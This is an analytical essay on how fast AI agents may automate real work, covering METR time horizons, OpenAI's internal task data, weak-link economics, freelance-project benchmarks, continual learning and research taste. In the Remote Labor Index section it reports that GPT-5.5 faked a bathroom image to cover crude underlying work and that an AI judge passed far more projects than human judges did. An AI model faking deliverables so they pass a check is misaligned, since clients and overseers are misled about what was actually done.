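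Agents could also gain a nine of reliability by catching their own mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of those errors leaves a fault in only 0.1% of steps. Ord took the good fit of his first model as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from earlier failures. If he was right, better self-correction could let agents complete considerably longer tasks even if they made as many mistakes as before.

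### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks are easier to score than most jobs because they come with clear instructions and a program can grade the result. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin lists further differences that METR acknowledges: the agents don't have to deal with anyone else, few tasks limit their resources, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few. He concludes that the test provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many office workers.

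OpenAI has published figures on its own researchers' work, which isn't tidy in this way. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November. The figures below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

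| Tasks that would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent that can do some tasks that take days still failed at about two thirds of tasks that take half a day to a day. But the success rates count against Witkin's strongest claim. On OpenAI's own messy work, they doubled in seven months for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones, so the rapid progress on METR's tasks was not just an artefact of the test.

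Success also varied widely by type of work, so a single horizon for "research" averages over large differences. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that serves models to users. From August to October, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that over the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar describes the November rates as success without intervention, but adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Such mistakes are undiscovered rework, which also made chip projects look 90% finished.

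Naam used these data to argue that the popular charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He put the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He also estimated METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. About five points on the index had corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. These estimates were about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons for real tasks.

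Much of this gap may come from how the two sides measure a task. METR warns that its times are for a new hire or freelancer, who has to learn the project first. Naam reports that an expert who already knows the work might be up to ten times faster, so a METR task of 9 hours might take an OpenAI researcher 53 minutes. The messiness of real work might then explain the remaining gap, which is about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. METR had found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and they also do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs tests on it. But ten times is the top of the estimated range, so messiness could explain much more of the gap.

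### Work that only people can grade

Epoch AI tested six recent models as agents on its own staff's work, and graders marked the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that no model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two have nearly the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

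The averages of 82% and 65% measure the quality of the models' work, not how often they succeeded. By the employee standard, their success rate was zero. A manager would have had to revise every report before it was finished, but might have been quite satisfied with the reports as first drafts. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings.

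The agents also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a bad sign for self-correction, because an agent that can't tell that a report is weak has no reason to improve it. In programming, a failed test can expose a mistake even when the agent's judgment is poor, but there is no comparable test for whether a research question is uninteresting.

METR's November update included tasks that are hard to verify. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify work will remain difficult to establish.

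Models have improved even at designing tests. A year earlier METR had rated their test designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics mainly by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. Training a model to choose a good research direction is harder, because good choices are difficult to define and can take months to confirm. Agents may therefore become reliable at coding experiments well before they become reliable at deciding which ones to run.

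### A fixed delay or a widening gap

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons grew from 44 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to at least 12 hours for Mythos Preview. This gap can widen without reliability falling behind. If both horizons double at the same pace, the gap in hours doubles too, while the ratio between them and the number of months by which the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon stay the same.

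| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | 13.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at least 4 |

Until February 2026, the gap between 50% and 80% time horizons seemed to be widening. A reader of *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* noted that 80% horizons appeared to have returned to their older, slower trend after OpenAI's o3 model, while 50% horizons had kept rising fast. Another reader replied that some METR staff suspected the recent 50% estimates were noisy. METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March, and by April it estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. With Mythos Preview, the ratio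 of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon returned to about 4, though it would be higher if the model's true 50% horizon is far above 16 hours.

Model release dates also give a direct measure of the delay between 50% and 80% reliability. Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about an hour at 80% success, twelve months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do them at 50%. Mythos Preview could do 4-hour tasks at 80%, five to eight months after the 50% horizon passed 4 hours, which METR's revised estimates place between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November. So on METR's tasks, 80% reliability has followed 50% reliability by five months to a year, and the delay shows no clear sign of growing.

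Naam claims that the gap between the charts and real work is growing. He grants that exponential growth would soon make up for even a large gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take less than two years if horizons double every 131 days. But he found that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the charts implied.

OpenAI's success rates from March and October somewhat support this. METR's formula can be fitted to each month's two rates by using the midpoint of each range of task lengths on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon then rises from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, a rate of doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, a rate of doubling every 19 months.

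A small error could reverse that result, because both 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks used in the calculation. If the October success rate on tasks of 4 to 8 hours had been 31% instead of 35%, the fitted 80% horizon would have been 32 minutes instead of 16, and it would have doubled about every five months, like the 50% horizon. Worse performance on long tasks would again have made the agents look more reliable on short ones.

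Changes in what researchers ask for could also slow growth in the 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests are hopeless whatever their length, because they are too vague or the agent lacks access to something it needs, and that on the rest the agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of work. To succeed at 80% of all requests, it must succeed at 94% of the rest, which limits it to short tasks. If researchers become more ambitious and 18% of requests are hopeless, it must succeed at nearly 98% of the rest. The 80% horizon then falls by 59%, enough to cancel more than one doubling in the agent's ability, while the 50% horizon falls by only 7%. Some such shift is plausible, since OpenAI says its researchers are giving agents increasingly complex tasks. Naam's adjustment allows for hopeless requests, but the trend would still be misleading if their share changed by a few percentage points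 and the adjustment stayed the same.

The evidence therefore favours a roughly fixed delay for tidy software tasks at 80% success, but it is unclear whether the same holds for real work. OpenAI could answer much of that question by giving successive models the same few hundred real tasks, including many short ones, and having people grade the results.

When agents will reach 99% success on 8-hour tasks in METR's tidy format depends on which curve is right. If horizons keep doubling every 131 days from Mythos Preview's level, agents would get there in early 2028 with a constant failure rate, or in the middle of 2029 with a failure rate that declines during a task. METR's logistic curve gives the spring of 2028 starting from Mythos Preview, and the spring of 2030 starting from the first figures for Opus 4.6.

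## When a few unautomated tasks hold back the rest

An AI that was perfectly reliable at most of a job would still leave the rest to people, and their part could then set the pace of the whole. Take a market report that needs 100 hours of work. If AI does 90 of those hours' work instantly, the analyst still has 10 hours to do, so the report is ready 10 times sooner. If AI does 99 hours' work, it is ready 100 times sooner. When AI takes over a share *f* of the working time and does that part *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

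1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

However large *k* becomes, this cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*). Computer scientists call the rule Amdahl's law.

Because of this limit, steady automation can look slow for years and then sudden. In the next table, AI takes over tasks that took another tenth of the original working time each year, and does them instantly.

| Year | Working time automated | Speed-up of the whole job |
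|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 50% | 2 |
| 8 | 80% | 5 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 |
| 10 | 100% | no limit |

The ninth year brings more than half of the gain made in the first nine years. The last tenth of the job holds back the whole, even though it is no harder to automate than the other tenths. Weak links, the tasks that limit a process however well the rest goes, can therefore explain why a nearly automated process delivers little. Whether the last tasks take a long time to automate is a separate question.

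How much automation speeds up work depends on the share of working time it saves, which can differ greatly from the share of cases it handles. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating reviews inside organizations, warns that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases are more expensive than average. If AI handles 90% of insurance claims, but the other 10% used to take 40% of the staff's time, the office can process claims only 2.5 times as fast.

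### Chains and substitutes

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production in which the qualities of all the steps are multiplied together. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's point that making one step more reliable raises the value of improving every other step. Suppose a product sells for $100 if both of its production steps succeed and is otherwise worthless. If the first step succeeds half the time, raising the second step's success rate from 80% to 90% adds $5 to the product's average value. If AI makes the first step perfect, the same improvement adds $10. So as firms automate more of a process, they have more reason to spend money on improving the remaining steps.

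Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Suppose a worker divides the day equally between two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day it gets. The product of the two qualities is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A machine that does the first task at a quality of 0.4 is worse than the worker, but it frees the worker to spend the whole day on the second task, which raises the product to 0.4. In the model, workers' income can rise under partial automation because their remaining tasks become more valuable. Firms may also have to automate several tasks together or none, so adoption can jump even while machines improve smoothly. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, the usual indices of jobs' exposure to AI overstate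 how many workers it will displace, because they add up the risk task by task.

Most work is less strict than a chain in which one failure ruins everything. Economists measure how strict it is with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, buyers reduce the ratio in which they use it by about σ%. At σ = 0 they cannot adjust at all, as with left and right shoes. For two equally important tasks with outputs *A* and *B*, a standard formula for total output is

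*Y* = (½*A*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*B*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Both tasks start at an output of 1 in the next table. AI then multiplies *A* while *B* stays the same.

| σ | Total output when *A* = 100 | Total output when *A* is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | unlimited |
| 2 | 30 | unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution between two tasks (σ) is below 1, doing more and more of one task can raise total output only up to a limit, so the other task is a weak link. If σ is 1 or higher, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of the other.

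### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this formula to the American economy with σ = 0.3. Studies of how easily firms replace labour with machines mostly put that elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower, because the studies' estimates also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. They also note that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. This is what one would expect if computing cannot easily replace other inputs.

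If AI does tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP without limit, and nothing else changes, GDP rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Unlimited cognitive labour, which accounts for an estimated third of GDP, would raise it by just under a fifth. These results are very sensitive to σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.75, unlimited cognitive labour would more than triple GDP.

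"Nothing else changes" is a strong condition because it means the people whose work AI takes over do nothing afterwards. Jones and Tonetti's equations also cover the case where these people move to the remaining tasks. The next table gives the factor by which output grows when AI does some tasks without limit, in an economy where all tasks matter equally and equally capable people did all of them at first.

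| Tasks automated | People stay put, σ = 0.3 | People move, σ = 0 | People move, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 27 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 720 |

The column for σ = 0 matches the limits of 10 and 100 for a single job because the analyst in that example also spent all the time freed by automation on the unautomated tasks. Moving people to those tasks makes a tenfold difference at 90% automation and a hundredfold difference at 99%. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, assumes by default that people can move freely between tasks, and treats the case where they can't move at all separately. The truth is presumably in between, because people can change jobs but often need time to retrain.

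Growth over time depends on whether the weak links ever disappear. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled an economy in which automation spreads at a pace set from outside the model, and neither machines nor people get better at any task. They found that bottlenecks may restrain growth, but that growth can explode if AI fully automates both the production of goods and the discovery of ideas. Charles Jones and Tonetti let machines and people improve, and let new ideas speed up automation, which in turn produces more ideas. They simulate three futures: people always remain necessary for some tasks, the share of such tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do everything.

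In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines keep improving as they have across American business, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always require people, incomes then become infinite before 2060, meaning the model breaks down. If some tasks do always require people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year by introspection.

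The slow simulation depends on assumptions that may not hold for advanced AI. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of machines' advantage across American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Both simulations also base their pace on machines built for particular tasks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of the framework but expects automation to come earlier than Charles Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links.

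These figures concern GDP and don't forecast when AGI will arrive. Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only once the vast majority of weak links are gone. An AI could do virtually all cognitive work while construction and nursing still held back the economy. Weak links inside AI research, however, could slow the arrival of AGI itself.

### Does the list of tasks end?

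Korinek and Suh (2024) address timing more directly in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide all human work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, mainly meaning how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and that level grows exponentially, as computing power has. The set of tasks never changes, because a new job such as writing prompts for AI only recombines existing tasks, such as reading and judging an answer.

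Everything then depends on how many tasks are very complex. If there is a most complex task, full automation arrives on a definite date, *T* years from the start. In Korinek and Suh's simplest version, the share of tasks still unautomated after *t* years is

1 − *t*/*T*

If complexity has no upper limit, and ever more complex tasks become steadily rarer, the share is instead

e^(−λ*gt*)

where *g* is the growth rate of the machines' level and λ is larger when complex tasks are rarer. This share never reaches zero. Korinek and Suh use a decline of 1% a year as business as usual, and set *T* at 20 or 5 years to match a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. The dates for full automation are therefore inputs to the model, and it provides no independent evidence for them.

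Even if the list of tasks is endless, AGI need not be far away, because it requires automating virtually all cognitive work, not every task. Korinek and Suh start with about 39% of tasks unautomated. That share would take 367 years to fall to 1% if it declined by 1% a year, but a little over five years if it halved every year.

The strongest argument for an upper limit on task complexity is that people do all these tasks with brains of limited size. For cognitive work, this argument seems hard to refute in principle, but the limit could be so high that machines take many decades to reach it. Tasks can also stay with people for reasons unrelated to complexity. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, whom society may not want to replace.

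They also simulate a mixed scenario, the closest of theirs to a last stretch, in which AI automates a large share of tasks within a few years but a long tail of tasks remains. Wages collapse at first because machines displace workers faster than the economy can build up capital. Around the ninth year, capital catches up, labour becomes scarce again, and wages start growing again.

In early data, a list that ends looks nearly the same as one that doesn't. The next table compares a list that ends after 20 years with one that never ends but has shrunk by the same amount by year 5.

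| Year | Unautomated, list ends | Unautomated, list never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 50% | 56% |
| 15 | 25% | 42% |
| 20 | 0% | 32% |

During the first five years, the two never differ by as much as one percentage point. A better signal is the fraction of the remaining tasks that AI takes over each year. That fraction rises from 5% in the first year to 10% in the eleventh and 20% in the sixteenth if the list ends, but stays just under 6% if it never does. Measuring it would require a fixed list of tasks that included many rare and awkward ones. Growth statistics would be much less useful, because the three futures remain indistinguishable for 75 years in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation.

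### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is probably the best existing test of how often AI can complete entire paid projects. Its 240 freelance projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

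*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. The newer rates below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Model | Projects done at professional quality |
|---|---|
| Best agent at the test's release | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
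| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports a slightly higher rate for Fable 5, 16.1%. The best rate rose more than sixfold in under eight months, though a more favorable test setup may account for part of the increase. Agents now get up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent critiques the work until it accepts the result or the budget runs out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for most others.

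A client's approval depends on the whole result, so agents can do most parts of a project well and still have a low approval rate. If every project had ten independent parts and all ten had to be acceptable, an approval rate of 2.5% would mean that agents got 69% of the parts right, and 15.8% would mean 83%. To reach 90% approval, they would need to get 99% of the parts right. Real projects are not so regular, but the example shows how steady improvement in the parts can leave the approval rate low at first and then raise it quickly.

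Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, whereas on METR's software tasks they did worse on longer tasks. They still could not transcribe music, which can be quick for a skilled person, but current models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. This is consistent with Korinek and Suh's ranking, which is based on the computation machines need, but it means that nobody can find the last tasks to be automated simply by looking for those that take people longest.

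The best agent tested still fails to complete 84% of the projects, so it is too early to see a tail of hard projects in the results. Even a perfect score would leave some remote work untested. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. An architect, for example, also has to find out what the client wants and deal with later changes.

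Automating the judging would have hidden much of the remaining gap. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier AI models' projects, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model, which was crude and untextured.

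### Moravec's paradox and Erdil's case

The tasks usually expected to be automated last are the ones people find easy. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts, but that it was very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) notes, for example, that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not mark out each cat in a photograph as well as people could until the 2010s.

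Moravec explained the paradox by evolution, which has had far longer to perfect old skills such as sight and movement than recent ones such as arithmetic. Christiano also invoked evolution for driving. Erdil finds this explanation important but incomplete, because communication is also an old skill and computers exchange information much faster than people. He still uses the paradox to predict the order in which AI will automate jobs. On this reasoning, AI would master sensory and physical skills late. It could prepare a plumber's quotes and invoices years before a robot could replace a pipe behind a kitchen wall.

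Physical tasks that remain unautomated could hold back the economy for a long time without delaying AGI, which concerns cognitive work. Software only needs to be copied, but *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) notes that robots would still have to be manufactured even if they learned to do most manual jobs.

In a later essay, Erdil extends the paradox to remote work, meaning jobs people can do from home on a computer, where it concerns cost and speed. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at research tasks that involve many steps. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI moves to tasks for which human brains are better adapted. Replacing all remote workers would then take at least as much computing power as their brains provide.

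He estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10²¹, equivalent to 4 million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, spending $10 trillion a year would buy 10²⁶ operations per second in about 20 years, around ten times the total for all living people. This is one reason his median estimate for when AI will fully automate remote work is about 20 years away. The other is that he expects Nvidia's revenue growth to slow, as growth did for internet companies after 2000. If its revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion a year, roughly his estimate of the value of the world's remote work, in seven or eight years. He gives full automation within ten years about a 30% chance.

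Erdil's computing argument is about when there will be enough machines to do all the work, which could be well after the first machine can do it. A laboratory with an AI that matched experts at every remote job would have AGI for those jobs even if it could afford to run only 10,000 copies. Erdil may also overestimate the computing power needed, because he compares chips with every human brain and only some people do remote work. If one person in ten did, the requirement would be a tenth as large. His doubts about whether AI could speed up its own research matter more for the date of the first such system.

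According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls the paradox neither true nor useful, and argues that it reflects what AI researchers value more than it reflects the facts. Its examples seem hand-picked. They leave out tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as adding two small numbers, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. Jones and Tonetti rely partly on the paradox to justify their assumption that the next tasks to be automated are, on average, those that use the most labour.

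Earlier predictions about which tasks would resist automation have been unreliable. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computerization to depend on programmers' ability to plan for every contingency. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes how later developments in machine learning overturned that prediction and a subsequent one. People who are confident about which tasks will be automated last should probably be less so.

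### Getting around a missing task

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a firm that can give AI several consecutive steps and have a person check only the final output. This can make it worthwhile to automate a step that people do better than AI.

For example, suppose an analyst needs 8 minutes to prepare some data and 10 minutes to check any piece of AI work. The AI gets each step right 90% of the time, works instantly, and starts again if the check fails. Using it for the data alone would take an average of 10/0.9 = 11.1 minutes of checking, so the analyst should do that step by hand. But if the AI also drafts the report, the whole job takes 8 + 11.1 = 19.1 minutes when the analyst prepares the data, and 10/0.81 = 12.3 minutes when the AI does both steps and the analyst checks only the finished report.

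Demirer and colleagues find some evidence of this. Similar steps occur in many business processes, and AI is more likely to do a given step where it also does the neighbouring ones. This is a correlation, and they used a language model to order the steps in part of their data, but the pattern also appears in processes that practitioners had ordered. In their model, better AI may change little until it is reliable enough for a longer chain, and then the firm hands over several steps at once. Handing over steps together helps with those that AI does somewhat worse than people, but if AI cannot do a step at all, the chain has to stop there.

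Money can also flow toward the tasks that lag. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve at a task as they gather data on it. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, investors put proportionally more capital into tasks with little data, because those are holding back the rest, and this partly offsets the original imbalance. The incentive is the same as in Kremer's model, where a better first step doubled the value of improving the second. It suggests that the last tasks will receive far more effort than they do today.

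Finally, a general-purpose system may gain many tasks at once. The economists' models mostly assume that tasks are automated in order, but tasks often share a missing ability. If 100 equally long tasks make up the last 10% of a job's working time, and 60 of them need only an AI that can learn from experience on the job, one advance would cut the remainder from 10% to 4% and raise the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 25 times. The Remote Labor Index hints at such broad gains. Fable 5 did visibly better than earlier models at jewellery design, animation and floor plans, although its work in all three examples still fell short of professional quality. But if the other 40 tasks also require a second ability, the first advance would not automate them, and they may still hold up the job.

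## Abilities that present methods may not supply

Some of the tasks left to people may depend on an ability that AI developers do not yet know how to build. In the earlier explanations of slow finishes, developers succeed by doing more of the same work, such as running a system longer to expose rarer faults or automating one task after another. But if an ability is missing, they make almost no progress this way. They have to wait for a new method, after which the rest may go quickly, as it did when long-read sequencing let scientists finish the human genome.

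Such a wait is hard to forecast. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding the method. The median wait is then 6.6 years, and if they still haven't found it after five years, the median remaining wait is still 6.6 years. Test scores can't be used to predict when the wait will end. But the wait does depend on how hard people search. If AI tools let researchers try ideas twice as fast, the median falls to 3.3 years.

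Several abilities could be missing at once. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that a very strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have found few so far. Suppose five are missing and each has a 10% chance of being found every year. Finding them all would take 50 years on average if researchers have to find them in order, and about 22 if they can look for all five at once. Abram, Tsvi's opponent in the debate, replies that AI researchers can try again whenever they fail, so they can fix shortcomings one at a time. He also thinks AI could help find the missing ideas long before it has every human ability.

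### Learning on the job

People get better at a job by doing it, but language models mostly do not, because what they have learned is stored in their weights, numbers that developers adjust during training and then leave fixed. Learning on the job in this way is called continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from January 2026, explains that it is difficult because the weight changes that teach a neural network something new overwrite what it knew before. Brains avoid this by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while the neocortex changes slowly.

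In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel described a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that her recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought this missed that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build one training programme for the way the biologist's laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task that only her laboratory does.

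The engineering time for such programmes adds up. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, cites an account from Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI, of one engineer spending a week correcting one failure in a leading model. At that rate, teaching a model 100 skills specific to one laboratory would take an engineer about two years. A week's work is well worth it for a skill like using a web browser, which millions of workers need, but not for a skill that applies only to one laboratory's slides.

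AI companies were paying for a great deal of this training. Patel argued that the spending was pointless if models were about to learn on the job, and that AGI was not imminent if they weren't. He rejected the reply that companies would automate AI research first and leave the learning problem to the automated researchers. He thought it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people had failed to solve for most of a century. He expected human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years and to come gradually rather than through a single breakthrough.

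A commenter thought that AI could shorten the wait for AGI without learning as people do. If it did nearly all the coding and helped to interpret experiments, it might compress 5 to 15 years of research into one to three. Copies of a model could also pool their experience. If a model needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person, 10,000 copies working together could learn a skill ten times as fast as one person. Pooling doesn't work for tasks that can't be attempted thousands of times in parallel, such as the commenter's example of winning a war.

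Patel returned to the subject in June 2026. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimated that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even 20 trillion is 100,000 times what a person takes in. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he considered whether present methods might be enough anyway. New employees often need six months to become useful, so a model that could keep six months of work in its context window (the text it can consult during a session) might not have to change its weights. He doubted that this would be enough, partly because the model would lose what it had learned unless developers found a way to put it into the weights.

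By November, Patel had changed his forecast but still saw the same gap in models' abilities. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still says that models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems, he says, but it can't be his video editor. Eleven months earlier, he had called it implausible that AI could do AI research without those abilities. He now thinks it can, because researchers have good measures of progress, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

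Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, which will probably turn out to be too early. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, from August, describes agents that still depend on notes in text files, which software inserts into the model's context when they seem relevant. The notes are often irrelevant. For example, Claude might end an answer about fruit flies by connecting it to the user's job search. Some evidence suggests that better learning doesn't require abandoning neural networks. Abram pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers got models to about the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with roughly as much text as a person learns from.

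### Research taste

Research taste is the ability to choose problems and ideas worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out. *TastyBench* treats it as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from the same machines. If a laboratory can run 100 large experiments a year and 5 of them produce useful results, choosing well enough to get 10 is worth as much as doubling its computing power. Taste therefore matters a good deal in forecasts of takeoff.

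Evaluations from 2026 give conflicting results on how good models' research taste is. According to an August forecast update from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, preliminary results from P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with "expert humans" on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers. P-Zero had not yet published the evaluation.

For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, had experienced researchers discuss which was better, and asked models to choose. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than chance. One reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that the test was unfair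 to both the researchers and the model, since the researchers seemed to have spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the model could not search the web.

P-Zero's tasks have verifiable answers, whereas Baig and colleagues scored models by whether they shared the researchers' preferences. A model with better judgment than the researchers would therefore lose points on Baig and colleagues' test. That probably doesn't explain Fable 5's result, because the model scored only 48% when it reasoned briefly, which looks more like guessing than superior judgment.

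Models can learn to pick promising ideas when the outcomes are on record. A small model trained on pairs of ideas with known benchmark results picked the better idea 77% of the time, against 61% for GPT-5. Models also do well at criticizing finished work. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard had Claude review papers that paid human experts had already reviewed. Former journal editors preferred Claude's review in 87% of the pairs they read, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*. The editors judged only ten pairs, though, and finding a paper's weaknesses is easier than deciding what to study.

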